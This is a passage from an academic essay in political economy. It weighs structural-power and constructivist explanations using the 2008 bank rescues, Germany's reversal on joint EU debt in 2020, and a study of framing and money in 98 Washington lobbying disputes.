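The terms in the table add another complication, because American capital was cheap. Three weeks earlier Warren Buffett had bought preference shares in Goldman Sachs that paid 10 per cent, twice what Paulson asked. A bank offered cheap capital by a government that would not vote its shares has less reason to refuse than one offered capital at 12 per cent with interference in its dividends and bonuses. Some of the nine may therefore have been glad to accept, so their agreement is weaker evidence of Paulson's power than it seems. Kovacevich's objection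 remains good evidence, since he did not want the money even on those terms.

### What the rescues cost

A government that buys shares in every bank can use its gains on the sound ones to offset its losses on the others. If the sound banks refuse, taxpayers hold stakes only in the weak ones. Culpepper and Reinke conclude that American taxpayers shared in the banks' recovery because their government had been able to insist that sound banks take part.

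The Treasury later extended the programme to smaller banks. In total, it put about $205 billion into 707 banks and got back about $227 billion. Goldman Sachs repaid its $10 billion in June 2009 and then paid $1.1 billion to buy back its warrants.

Britain put £20.3 billion into Lloyds, which had taken over HBOS, and recovered £21.2 billion by 2017. It put £45.5 billion into RBS and had recovered about £35 billion when it sold its last shares in May 2025, by which time the bank had been renamed NatWest. Britain lost nearly £10 billion on the two banks together, not counting interest on the money it borrowed to buy the shares.

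HSBC's refusal to take government capital explains only a small part of Britain's loss on the rescue. The American government earned about $1.7 billion in dividends and warrants on the $25 billion it put into JPMorgan, a comparable bank. A similar profit on HSBC would have covered perhaps a tenth of the shortfall at RBS. RBS had bought much of the Dutch bank ABN Amro at the top of the market in 2007 and would have been a bad investment under any scheme.

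The American profit also makes the rescue look better than it was. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to watch the spending, estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 for assets worth about $176 billion. By that measure the government gave the banks and the insurer AIG a large subsidy, then made a profit because markets recovered. The banks also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, under its emergency programmes. So the nine banks could not refuse the rescue, but its terms were generous. The difference between the two countries in who took part is better evidence about power than the difference in cost.

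### The same diagnosis with different results

The same-idea test counts against the constructivists if outcomes vary with power when policymakers share the same ideas. The 2008 bank rescues are a strong test. British and American officials talked to each other throughout, and both had concluded that the banks were short of capital, that the state would have to supply it, and that it was better for all the large banks to take part. In Britain only two weak banking groups took state capital, while in the United States every bank that officials asked took it.

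The case also bears on Blyth's claim that people in a deep crisis cannot tell what their interests are. In October 2008, bankers faced something close to Knightian uncertainty about their assets, because nobody could price bundles of mortgages that had stopped trading. Yet the heads of HSBC, Barclays and Wells Fargo all knew that they did not want the state as a shareholder, even if they were unsure what their banks were worth.

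A constructivist can reply that the ideas were the same only at a general level. Paulson had spent September planning to buy the banks' bad loans and disliked anything resembling nationalisation, which is one reason the shares the Treasury bought carried no votes. Gordon Brown's Labour government worried less about ownership and more about appearing to reward bankers, and the chief executive of RBS, Fred Goodwin, lost his job. These beliefs could well explain the price and the conditions, but they don't explain why HSBC was able to refuse government capital.

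Woll gives a rival structural account in a 2016 article and in her earlier book, which compares three pairs of countries: the United States and Britain, France and Germany, and Ireland and Denmark. Woll (2016) agrees that differences in lobbying cannot explain why some bailouts cost so much more than others, but she thinks finance is strongest when it stays "collectively inactive". If banks fail to organise their own rescue, the government has to pay for one. Where banks felt obliged to contribute, as in Denmark, the public paid less. An industry can thus gain from being badly organised, contrary to what a student of lobbying would expect.

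The French case supports Woll more than it does Culpepper and Reinke. France got its six largest banks to take state capital together, even though BNP Paribas earned a large share of its income abroad and should have been able to hold out as HSBC did. In Germany, Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, said he would be ashamed to take state money, and the government was left with weaker banks such as Commerzbank. French banks had long had close ties to the state, where many of their senior managers had started their careers, and such ties are hard to measure as a share of revenue. The size of the industry matters too. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* adds that countries with larger financial sectors had larger bailouts relative to their economies.

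### Bell and Schmidt on institutions

The best reply to the structural objection came from a critic of the constructivists, Stephen Bell of the University of Queensland. Constructivists had complained that older theories treat people as prisoners of their institutions and so cannot explain how institutions change. In *Do We Really Need a New 'Constructivist Institutionalism' to Explain Institutional Change?* (2011), Bell argued that they were attacking the most rigid version of historical institutionalism, the school that explains present policy by the accumulated effects of past decisions. He defended a looser version, in which people interpret their situation and have "bounded discretion", and the institutions they work in can give them powers as well as limits.

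Bell argued that Schmidt, Hay and Blyth reduce institutions to ideas. In his view, they write as if institutions constrain people but define institutions as meanings in people's heads, which cannot constrain anyone very firmly. He added in a footnote that some of Schmidt's formulations are "veering close" to postmodern views in which there is nothing outside interpretation. Bell also cited Hay's own complaint about Blyth, that treating crises as moments of Knightian uncertainty risks turning them into "something of a black box".

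Schmidt (2012), in *A Curious Constructivism*, answered that Bell had made the three of them sound far more radical than they are. She had repeatedly written that discourse is one of several factors in policy, along with the problems governments face, the policies they inherit, their preferences and their political institutions. She also found that Bell made no use of his abstract argument about structures in his own study of how the Reserve Bank of Australia handled the country's foreign deficit in the 1980s and 1990s. In her reading, the study showed officials using ideas to define their interests and strategies, as constructivists say people do. She ended by claiming him for her side: "I, for one, welcome him to the conversation."

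Bell declined the welcome in *Where Are the Institutions?* (2012), replying that he had quoted Schmidt at length and that the quotations supported his reading. For her, institutions are the background against which people find meaning, or the result of their thoughts and words, and she had reported that constructivists "insist that institutions are ideas". Such a theory can explain how people change an institution by talking about it, but it explains little about how the institution changed them first. Bell agreed that people, ideas and institutions all matter, and he wanted scholars to study how each shapes the others over time instead of ranking them in advance.

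By then Hay and Bell agreed about most practical questions, but they still disputed whether an institution is anything more than what people believe about it. Hay's defence is that nobody can think away a shared belief alone. This reduces their disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because Bell argues that institutions also have effects that nobody believes in or has noticed. Marc Hudson, in *#AWalkinthepark*, a post he wrote while working through the exchange for his doctorate, was persuaded that Schmidt's approach deserves its separate name.

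Schmidt could say that Paulson's threat at his meeting with the bankers worked because Kovacevich believed it. Bell could say that Paulson could use the regulators' powers because American law had established them long before anyone in the room had a view about them. Both statements are true. But British regulators could also have raised HSBC's capital requirement, and HSBC could have met it with money earned in Hong Kong, which it had whatever the Treasury believed. On this evidence, Bell was right to insist that something besides people's beliefs and arguments matters, though here it was the bank's money more than an institution.

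### Threats that ministers believe

In a footnote to his rejoinder to Schmidt, Bell announced a forthcoming article on how ideas shape the structural power of business. He later studied the City of London with Andrew Hindmoor, of the University of Sheffield. They develop the constructivist reply that structural power depends on what ministers expect investors to do.

Suppose a bank pays £2 billion a year in tax and says it will move abroad if the government brings in a levy worth £1 billion a year. A minister who puts the chance of its leaving at 60 per cent expects to lose £1.2 billion and drops the levy. One who puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose £400 million and goes ahead. The bank and the country's dependence on it are the same in both cases, but only the first minister has yielded to structural power. She may also come to think that taxpayers might have to rescue the bank, which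 would make losing it seem less of a disaster.

Bell and Hindmoor (2015) argue in *Taming the City?* that this happened in Britain. Before the crisis, officials made financial policy largely out of public view, and most of them assumed that markets were efficient. Both of these strengthened the banks. Afterwards the public paid attention, and politicians became more assertive and revised their ideas about finance. The main example is ring-fencing. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, recommended that large banks keep ordinary deposits in a separate company, protected from losses on trading. It put the cost to the banks at £4–7 billion a year. The press reported that HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered might move their headquarters, but Parliament passed the law in 2013. It took effect in 2019, and none of the three banks has moved.

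Capital rules are the other example. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs its losses. A bank with £100 of loans and £3 of capital is insolvent once it loses more than £3, after which its creditors lose money or the state steps in. Shareholders tend to prefer that a bank hold little capital because they keep the profits in good years. For a long time before 2008, Britain let its banks hold less and less capital, which moved the risk to the state. The banks fiercely resisted the tighter rules introduced after the crisis, but lost. Bell and Hindmoor (2017), in *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, attribute the defeat to leaders' changed ideas, changes within the state that gave the Bank of England more capacity and independence, and the open political argument over banking.

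Ideas therefore have a definite but limited role. The banks' importance to the economy determines how much damage they could do, but how much weight ministers give that damage depends on beliefs. Schmidt might reasonably call this constructivism.

A materialist could reasonably reply, though, that ministers took the banks' threats to leave less seriously because those threats had become weaker. RBS and Lloyds belonged largely to the state after 2008 and could hardly threaten to emigrate. Leaving London also offered less of an escape because other countries were raising capital requirements, and Switzerland set requirements for its two big banks above the international minimum. Bell and Hindmoor's three causes also arrived together, so it is hard to tell how much effect the ideas had on their own. Public anger is especially hard to separate from ideas, because it can change what a minister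 believes but can also frighten her into acting against banks whose threats she still believes.

Bell and Hindmoor's argument explains threats better than refusals. HSBC could decline the government's money in October 2008, and did, whatever ministers believed. A threat to move a headquarters may go untested for decades, which leaves much more room for opinion about whether the bank would carry it out.

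### How much influence the banks recovered

Later concessions would be hard to explain if ministers had permanently learned to discount the banks' threats. In April 2015 HSBC said it was reviewing whether to keep its headquarters in London, and blamed regulation and tax. That July the chancellor, George Osborne, said he would cut the levy on banks' balance sheets in stages and, from 2021, stop charging it on their foreign operations. He offset this with an 8 per cent surcharge on bank profits, which also fell on smaller domestic lenders that had paid little or no levy. The change shifted part of the burden from banks that could move abroad to banks that couldn't. HSBC decided in February 2016 to stay.

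Osborne was already chancellor when the ring-fencing law passed, and HSBC's dependence on Britain hardly changed over the next two years. Culpepper and Reinke's measure therefore can't explain why he resisted one threat and accommodated the next. Bell and Hindmoor would say that he had come to believe the second threat. Less public attention would explain the change just as well, since a tax on foreign balance sheets was unlikely to make the front pages.

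The loosening went further in 2025, under a Labour government that badly wanted economic growth. In February the Treasury raised the legal threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion, which freed some smaller banks. In April the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to abolish the ring-fence altogether. Barclays did not sign, and its chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, defended the rule. This is an awkward fact for anyone who reads a bank's opinions off its balance sheet, because Barclays had the largest investment bank of the British lenders and seemed to have the most to gain from abolition. (It had also already paid for the separation.)

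In July Reeves told the City's annual Mansion House dinner that regulation was too often "a boot on the neck of businesses", and promised to reform the ring-fence while keeping it. Her November budget spared the banks an extra tax many had expected. The next day JPMorgan announced plans for a large new London headquarters, on condition that the business environment stayed favourable. We cannot know whether a bank tax would have stopped the project, and the Treasury had to guess too.

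In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the main measure of bank capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Before the crisis, the international minimum on that measure was 4 per cent.

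## Germany and joint European debt, 2010–12 and 2020

Other euro countries asked Germany to borrow jointly with them twice in ten years, both times while Angela Merkel was chancellor. She refused between 2010 and 2012, and in 2012 she and her finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, said there would be no joint bonds in their lifetimes. On 18 May 2020 she and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed that the European Commission borrow €500 billion and give it to the regions and industries that the pandemic had hit hardest. Two months later EU leaders agreed on Next Generation EU, a €750 billion recovery package.

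| | Grants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Franco-German proposal, 18 May 2020 | €500 billion | none |
| Commission proposal, 27 May | €500 billion | €250 billion |
| Leaders' agreement, 21 July | €390 billion | €360 billion |

A country that takes a loan repays it, while all the member states repay the grants through the EU budget. Germany pays the largest share of that budget, so the split between loans and grants mattered a great deal in Berlin. Eckhardt Rehberg, a Christian Democrat who supported the package, told parliament that Germany would pay in at least four times what it got back.

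### The refusal

The euro crisis began with Greece. According to Schneider and Slantchev, the EU's statistical agency questioned Greece's debt and deficit figures in a report published on 11 January 2010. By May Greece could no longer borrow on the markets, and the other euro states and the International Monetary Fund lent it €110 billion in return for deep spending cuts. As the crisis spread to Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, several politicians and the Commission suggested Eurobonds, which the members would issue together, with each liable if the others failed to pay. Germany insisted on conditional loans instead.

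Constructivists attribute Germany's refusal of Eurobonds to its ordoliberal tradition, which holds that whoever takes a risk must bear the loss. On this view, Eurobonds create moral hazard, because a government that expects others to cover its debts has less reason to limit them. Matthijs and McNamara (2015), in *The Euro Crisis' Theory Effect*, point out that other plausible explanations of the crisis were available in spring 2010. If people had blamed the design of the euro, for example, pooled debt would have been an obvious remedy. Instead, the prevailing explanation was overspending and poor competitiveness in particular countries.

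The best evidence for the constructivists is that this account fitted some of those countries badly. In 2007, before the crash, public debt was about 36 per cent of national output in Spain and 24 per cent in Ireland, compared with 64 per cent in Germany. Spain and Ireland got into trouble mainly because their housing markets and banks collapsed. In a conference paper, Engel treats the whole crisis as a problem of bank balance sheets, and agrees with Blyth that politicians relabelled private debts as the result of public overspending. Germany also used much of its bargaining power to get rules. In March 2012 twenty-five EU governments signed a treaty promising to write balanced-budget rules into national law. Such rules are of some use to a lender, but they also bound governments that owed Germany nothing.

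Germany also had material reasons to refuse joint debt. It could borrow more cheaply than nearly all the other euro members, and the ifo Institute in Munich estimated in August 2011 that Eurobonds could cost it €47 billion a year in extra interest, about 1.7 per cent of its output. The estimate assumed that joint bonds would pay the average of the members' rates. Economists who thought a large joint market would attract more buyers expected a lower cost, but even a finance minister with no ordoliberal beliefs had reason to dislike the risk.

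Iversen and Soskice (2017) give a structural explanation. Northern economies grew by restraining wages and exporting, while southern ones relied more on domestic demand, and a single currency did not suit both. They model the crisis negotiations as a war of attrition, in which each side bears mounting losses in the hope that the other will give in and pay for the adjustment.

German banks also had a lot to lose. The Bank for International Settlements put their claims on Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain at $465 billion at the end of 2009. Materialists often cite such figures, but the banks' exposure explains the rescue loans much better than it explains Germany's refusal of joint debt. A bank that had lent to Spain would have been safer if Germany had guaranteed Spain's borrowing. The rescue loans gave the banks much of what they needed at less risk to German taxpayers, because they let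 debtors repay their creditors without an indefinite German guarantee of new debt.

Business groups don't seem to have dictated the refusal either. Degner and Leuffen (2019) argue that vote-seeking governments respond more to citizens than to business when everyone is following a crisis, and they test this against German policy on euro reform. Heermann, Leuffen and Tigges (2024), in *Change to Stay the Same?*, draw on that work to explain Merkel's caution, and note that business groups had been more willing than voters to help other countries.

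Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit found in *Preferences for International Redistribution* that Germans' economic standing explained little of their views on the bailouts, while altruism and a cosmopolitan outlook explained more. Respecting those views served Merkel's material interest in keeping office. According to Schneider and Slantchev, 76 per cent of Germans did not want to help Greece, because they blamed the Greeks and did not expect the crisis to affect Germany. The first reason fits a constructivist explanation and the second a materialist one, so neither side can claim the figure for itself.

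When Blyth published a book on austerity in 2013, the political scientist Kindred Winecoff objected that each remedy for the crisis put the cost on different people, and that the fight was about who would pay. Farrell (2013) defended Blyth in *Austerity as an Idea*, agreeing that interests had played an important role but saying he thought people's ideas often explained why one coalition had formed and not another. Germany's refusal of joint debt fits both accounts, since the accepted story of the crisis and Germany's interest as a creditor were both reasons to refuse.

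### The reversal

At first the German government responded in 2020 much as it had in 2010–12. On 16 March the finance minister, now the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, called even loans from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, "premature". Merkel's televised address two days later did not mention Europe. On 25 March nine governments, including those of France, Italy and Spain, asked for joint debt to deal with a shock "for which no country bears responsibility". At a video summit the next day Merkel reportedly told the Italian prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, that such bonds would never come.

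Waas and Rittberger (2023), in *The Berlin puzzle*, use nine interviews with German and EU officials to explain what followed in three steps. First, the German government realised that a collapse of trade and of the euro would hurt the country, and that existing EU measures were inadequate. Governments then came to agree that the pandemic was nobody's fault, which made solidarity the accepted standard. Finally, Germany was isolated because it had endorsed solidarity while refusing to pay for it. The nine countries behind the letter produced 60 per cent of the EU's output and included Ireland, which usually sided with the more cautious north.

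Merkel's language changed within a month. On 23 April she told parliament that Europe had to show solidarity when times were hard "through no fault of anyone's", wording close to the letter's, and she used the words "Europe" or "European" 39 times. She still said that joint debt would require changes to the EU treaties. The Commission then proposed borrowing through the EU's ordinary budget, with an emergency clause in the treaties as its legal basis, which left the sceptics in Berlin without their main argument.

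In this account, the accepted story made it embarrassing for the German government to act on its preferences but did not change them. Waas and Rittberger found no evidence that the government had come to favour shared debt. This claim is weaker than Blyth's, because he thinks people rely on ideas to work out what their interests are.

Schramm (2023) interviewed 13 officials and business representatives for *Economic ideas, party politics, or material interests?* and concluded that material interests were decisive in 2020. In late March the Italian government was paying 2.4 per cent to borrow for ten years, almost three percentage points more than Germany, and officials feared that the EU's third-largest economy might lose access to the markets. German exports to other EU countries fell by 11 per cent that month, the biggest drop in thirty years. Merkel told parliament in April that Germany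 could do well in the long run only if Europe did.

The form of the fund also suited Germany. Scholz's French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, had wanted a separate fund, with every member jointly liable for its debts. Berlin insisted on a temporary fund inside the EU budget, which limited each country's liability to its share. *Nein to 'Transfer Union'* (Howarth and Schild 2021) finds the same German worry about moral hazard throughout both crises. A constructivist could therefore cite the fund's terms as evidence of ordoliberalism, although any cautious guarantor would want similar terms.

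Interests can help explain why Germany accepted grants, although Waas and Rittberger object that they explain only why it wanted a joint response. Italy's public debt was already about 135 per cent of its output before the pandemic, and another loan would have added to it. A German official who worried only about an Italian default therefore had good reason to prefer grants.

A ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court on 5 May may also have made Merkel move faster or go further, but it can't have started the change of course. The French and German governments had been working on a compromise since late March, and Schramm says that Merkel first hinted on 20 April that she might accept EU bonds. In March the European Central Bank had begun buying bonds on a huge scale to hold down borrowing costs, and one German official said the prevailing view in Berlin was that the bank "would always save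 the day". The court held that the bank had not shown that an earlier programme, begun in 2015, was proportionate, and gave it three months to do so. Otherwise, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The ruling did not cover the new purchases, but it made relying on them riskier, and on 13 May Merkel told parliament that the ruling was a reason to do more through economic policy.

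### What changed between the two crises

Germany had the same chancellor and the same ordoliberal tradition in both crises, so neither can explain its reversal on joint debt. The diagnosis changed from national mismanagement to bad luck, but the pandemic also damaged Germany's own economy far more than the euro crisis had. Explanations based on ideas and on interests therefore both predict the reversal. Crespy and Schramm's *Breaking the Budgetary Taboo* treats self-interest and the framing of the crisis as intertwined, which is probably right, but it doesn't measure the effect of either.

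In November 2011 Italy paid more than 7 per cent to borrow for ten years, over five points more than Germany. Investors were much more alarmed than in March 2020, yet Merkel refused Eurobonds, so fear of an Italian default wasn't enough to change her mind. The two crises differed in at least two other important ways. In 2011 German politicians could blame Italy for its debts, and the German economy grew by nearly 4 per cent, whereas in 2020 it shrank by about 4 per cent.

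Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which journalists called the "frugal four", are hard for both sides to explain. They too depended on the single market and could have argued that nobody was to blame, but they opposed grants until July. Schramm concedes that their material interests were similar to Germany's and that something else must explain the difference. He suggests Germany's special relationship with France.

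Size may also have mattered. A recovery fund could hardly borrow on good terms without Germany's backing, so a German refusal would probably have ended the project. A smaller country could leave the rescue of the single market to Germany and concentrate on reducing its own bill. Denmark and Sweden also had less at stake because they did not use the euro. In July the four got the grants cut by €110 billion and won bigger discounts on their payments to the EU budget. Moravcsik's account of European bargains would predict such concessions to governments that could more easily do without a deal. The moral pressure that Waas and Rittberger describe evidently worked less well on them.

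### Industry and the parties

On 12 May, six days before Merkel and Macron spoke, the main German industry federation, the BDI, joined its French and Italian counterparts in calling for a large European programme balancing grants and loans. But the government may not have been following its exporters. A business representative told Schramm that the associations had "jumped on a bandwagon", and according to Waas and Rittberger, most of the major business associations were still openly sceptical about sharing costs that spring. If exporters influenced Merkel, it was probably through what officials could see happening to trade, much as banks can influence ministers without lobbying them.

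One of Scholz's advisers, Jakob von Weizsäcker, had co-written a proposal in May 2010 for euro members to pool their debts up to 60 per cent of output. Waas and Rittberger credit the finance ministry with pushing Merkel's office towards joint debt. Schramm's interviewees said that Merkel's staff had prepared the plan with the French president's office, and that the announcement surprised civil servants in the finance ministry. Both accounts may be true, since a ministry can argue for a policy for weeks and still have no part in the final draft. But Schramm's evidence makes it hard to claim that the Social Democrats changed the policy by bringing the idea into government.

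The parties agreed about the pandemic but disagreed about what the fund meant. Heermann and colleagues' study of parliamentary debates found that Christian Democrats gave three reasons for supporting it: the EU might fall apart, Germany had an economic interest in the fund, and no country was to blame for the crisis. Alexander Dobrindt, of their Bavarian sister party, said it made a critical difference whether a neighbour had gambled away his pay or suffered a disaster. Scholz told parliament in February 2021 that the borrowing was a step towards a fiscal union, meaning a permanent sharing of taxes and debt. Rehberg flatly contradicted him. In March, the Christian Democrats and their sister party voted 214 to 8 for the EU budget that included the fund, and the Social Democrats voted 139 to none. Parliament approved it by 478 votes to 95, and 78 of the votes against came from the far-right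 Alternative for Germany.

This case is a rough test of whether ideas matter when interests are the same. Members of the German parliament faced the same crisis but split along party lines over whether to make joint borrowing permanent. Almost everyone in the governing parties supported adopting it. Beliefs about European integration influenced how long the change would last more than whether it happened.

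### Does blame change what voters will pay for?

Merkel's presentation of the crisis may have made the fund acceptable to voters. Soon after the announcement, Leuffen warned in *Merkel’s Corona-shift breaks with the past* that the German public might not support it. By November 2020, 47 per cent of Germans supported the recovery fund and 26 per cent opposed it, according to the survey that he and his colleagues used for their study of the debates. Among supporters of Merkel's party, 60 per cent were in favour. Green European Journal's *European Solidarity and the Politics of Blame and Reciprocity* reports that support for joint debt rose during the year. But Merkel was also the most popular politician in Germany at the time, and many of her supporters may have trusted her without caring much about who had caused the crisis.

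Experiments can separate the two influences better than polls. In *Who Deserves European Solidarity?*, Heermann, Koos and Leuffen (2022) gave about 4,800 Germans in spring 2020, and about 4,000 a year later, short descriptions of countries or regions that needed help, and asked them to rate their support for aid from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the details at random, such as whether a country had managed its public finances well before the pandemic.

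Participants were moderately more generous towards places that had been careful with money or had acted early against the virus. Respect for the rule of law and having taken in refugees when other countries asked mattered more. Each raised average support by between 0.35 and 0.5 points, and raised the share in favour of financial aid by 12 or 13 percentage points. Higher costs to the participant's own region strongly reduced support. In the 2020 survey, 63 per cent supported medical aid to another EU country, but only 44 per cent supported financial aid.

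Another German experiment, *Public acceptance of regional redistribution in Germany*, found the same preference for blameless recipients when people judged transfers between regions. So blame reduces willingness to share costs within a country as well as between countries, but people also weigh other things, including the price.

The experiments probably understate the effect of a crisis narrative. All participants knew there was a pandemic, and the researchers varied only how well each country had prepared for it. To test Merkel's argument directly, they would have had to attribute the same financial need to a virus for some participants and to overspending for others. People may also be more generous in a hypothetical survey choice than they would be about a real tax bill.

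### Joint borrowing after 2020

Scholz had called the recovery fund Europe's "Hamiltonian moment", after Alexander Hamilton, who had the American federal government take over the states' debts in 1790. Scholz became chancellor in December 2021. Another external shock followed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas deliveries to Europe. That September Scholz announced up to €200 billion to protect German households and firms from high energy prices, but he resisted calls for new joint borrowing to help the rest of the EU.

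Italy had caused neither the pandemic nor the invasion of Ukraine, so an outside cause was evidently not enough to persuade Germany to borrow jointly. Waas and Rittberger argue that people could still blame the countries most dependent on Russian gas, including Germany, for a risky energy policy. They also note that Germany had the money to look after itself. The second reason seems more important, because a government that can borrow cheaply on its own has little to gain from joint borrowing unless other countries' troubles threaten it.

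Later joint borrowing has mostly paid for defence and for Ukraine. In May 2025 EU governments approved a €150 billion fund that lends to member states for arms purchases, using the same emergency clause as in 2020. As Goldstein and Keohane would expect, a solution that governments had built into an institution was easier to use again. But Germany has not since agreed to grants for other member states on anything like the scale of 2020. Its Constitutional Court gave it a further reason for caution in December 2022, when it rejected complaints against the recovery fund partly because the borrowing was limited in amount, time and purpose.

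In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who had succeeded Scholz, had wanted to fund the loan from frozen Russian state assets. He accepted joint debt when Belgium, where most of the assets were held, would not agree.

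## Framing and coalitions in 98 Washington lobbying fights

The French treaties, the free-market turn and the bank rescues are famous because something large happened. They can't show how often a new account of a problem changes policy, because few people write about the speeches that had no effect. Estimating how often framing works requires a sample that includes failures in proportion to how often they occur.

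The political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech collected such a sample in Washington between 1999 and 2002.

### How they chose the issues

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on, including obscure ones. Organisations that lobby Congress must by law file regular reports. The team drew organisations at random from these reports, giving more weight to those that reported more activity, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each to name the last issue she had dealt with. The answers ranged from President Clinton's plan for permanent normal trade relations with China to the rate at which a public insurance scheme paid social workers in nursing homes.

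The researchers studied 98 issues and interviewed 315 lobbyists, congressional aides and officials. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together, and found 214 sides with 2,221 important participants. Most issues had two sides, one seeking a change and the other defending the existing policy. After 18 to 24 months, the researchers telephoned one person on each issue to ask whether the main argument was still the same. They followed the policies for four years.

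### Four new frames

Framing an issue means getting people to give more weight to one aspect of it than to others. A crisis narrative is a framing of a crisis. Reframing means introducing a new frame after the argument has begun, and the political scientist William Riker thought that skilled politicians did this all the time. In one of his examples, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop a shipment of nerve gas from Okinawa but could not get enough votes by arguing that it was dangerous. He argued instead that President Nixon had failed to consult the Senate, and won.

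Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, counted how many of the 98 issues were reframed. They called a reframing complete if the new frame came to dominate the debate, and partial if it changed the debate without dominating it. They found one complete reframing and three partial ones, together 4 per cent of the issues. Leaving out the 13 issues that had concluded before the follow-up raises the share only to 5 per cent.

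Nobody planned the one complete reframing. Telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills. The tax dated from 1898, when telephones were a luxury and the country was paying for a war with Spain. The companies assembled nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations and several that represented Mexican-Americans, who had some of the highest long-distance bills. Nobody organised against them, and in May 2000 the House voted for abolition with only two members opposed. The session ended before the Senate took it up. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and legislators who had considered the tax obsolete now treated it as $5 billion a year in revenue that they couldn't spare.

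In two of the partial cases, people in office introduced the new frame. The Bush administration added an argument about local control to a dispute over roads in national forests, and Republican senators brought abortion into a bankruptcy bill by trying to spare anti-abortion protesters from paying damages to clinics. An outside lobby introduced the new frame only on internet taxes, where shops with physical premises argued that untaxed online sales were unfair to them. Outside lobbyists were therefore responsible for at most one partial reframing in 98 issues.

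Policy changed far more often than the arguments did. It had changed on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after four, and 27 of those 40 changes were large. At least 36 of the 40 changed without a new frame. Most proposals still failed. Hojnacki said in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* that every new administration underestimates how hard it is to change existing policy.

### Why the arguments stayed the same

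The most basic reason is that opponents fight back. Lobbyists on both sides of a dispute over fuel economy standards could describe each other's arguments in great detail, so neither could have introduced a new frame without the other noticing. Organisations also invest in their arguments. Lockheed Martin's lobbyists had spent years collecting evidence that the company's C-130 transport plane did its job at a reasonable price, and switching to a different argument would have wasted much of that work.

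Lobbyists who change their arguments can also lose trust. A congressional aide who has persuaded her boss with one argument will not welcome a lobbyist who returns six months later with another. And when the wrong party is in power, waiting often takes less effort than looking for a new argument. During Clinton's last year the team met few lobbyists working on tax cuts and none trying to reframe them. Once George W. Bush took office, business lobbyists brought out their tax proposals in large numbers.

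Members of a coalition have to agree on a message, and a member that wants to change it may have to negotiate with the rest. Environmental groups and car makers both wanted less sulphur in petrol, but they disagreed about much else in clean-air policy, so their common case had to avoid those subjects. An organiser who builds a coalition first may be unable to change the message later.

In their book the researchers add that each policy has a community of officials, lobbyists and specialists who know the same facts, so anyone who offers a one-sided new account will soon hear from people who know what it omits. Constructivists can welcome this explanation because it says shared understanding helps keep policy stable, much as Blyth thinks institutions last while people share the ideas behind them. Blyth would probably also expect little reframing in Congress in ordinary years, when he thinks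 people can calculate what serves them. The count is therefore stronger evidence against the popular belief in spin than against constructivism.

### Money on both sides

Corporations, trade associations and professional bodies each spent about $2 million a year on lobbying, five times as much as the average citizen group. But the team found no correlation between spending and which side won. "We were all shocked," Baumgartner told Endeavors, a magazine at the University of North Carolina.

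The table shows the share of issues on which the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted. None of these shares differs reliably from 50 percent.

| Resource | Side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders and senior department officials as allies | 56% | 55 |
| Recent former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Spending on lobbying | 52% | 64 |
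| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| White House or party leaders in Congress as allies | 45% | 31 |

One reason is that rich organisations often fought each other. Another is that poor ones often had rich allies, or more allies than their opponents did. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff, wanted manufacturers to be allowed to make cheap copies of AIDS drugs for Africa. The drug industry's trade association, one of the most powerful lobbies in Washington, opposed it. But many citizen groups supported ACT UP and few organisations joined the industry, so the two sides were much more evenly matched than ACT UP and the trade association were.

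One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthier side tends to win on such issues, but their figures support this only for defenders of existing policy, who kept it on six of seven issues. Challengers with a large advantage got a change on five of twelve, or 42 per cent, which is about how often policy changed overall.

The team's statistical models, which hold several other factors constant, offer materialists better evidence. Among sides defending existing policy, the estimated chance of full success after two years was 76 per cent for the poorest fifth, relative to their opponents, and 94 per cent for the richest fifth. For challengers, the equivalent chances of winning some change were 17 and 32 per cent. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers. Business also beat the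 unions on nine of the eleven issues where they opposed each other, as Chibber would expect. Against coalitions that included citizen groups, it won on nine of sixteen.

Money may also have had its effect earlier, when existing policies were made. When the team wrote their book, American banks collected fees on student loans that the federal government guaranteed, so the banks took no risk, and they had successfully defended this arrangement in every Congress. The study counts such a victory as the survival of an existing policy, and its figures leave out the advantage that produced the policy, as Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge. A constructivist could make the same argument for frames, since an old frame that everybody accepts is never counted as a reframing.

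### Allies in office

Support from officials predicted success better than money did. About 40 per cent of the participants were government officials actively promoting one side. Of the resources a whole side could bring together, only the support of committee leaders and senior department officials was associated with success fairly consistently, and even that association was weak.

The president's support mattered much more. Defenders had an estimated 88 per cent chance of keeping the existing policy for two years when the administration was not pressing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. Challengers' chance of winning some change fell from 24 to 6 per cent when the administration opposed them. These estimates depend on only twelve issues where the administration wanted change and eighteen where it resisted. Presidents may also stay out of fights they expect to lose, so the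 figures probably overstate what a president could do for a weak cause.

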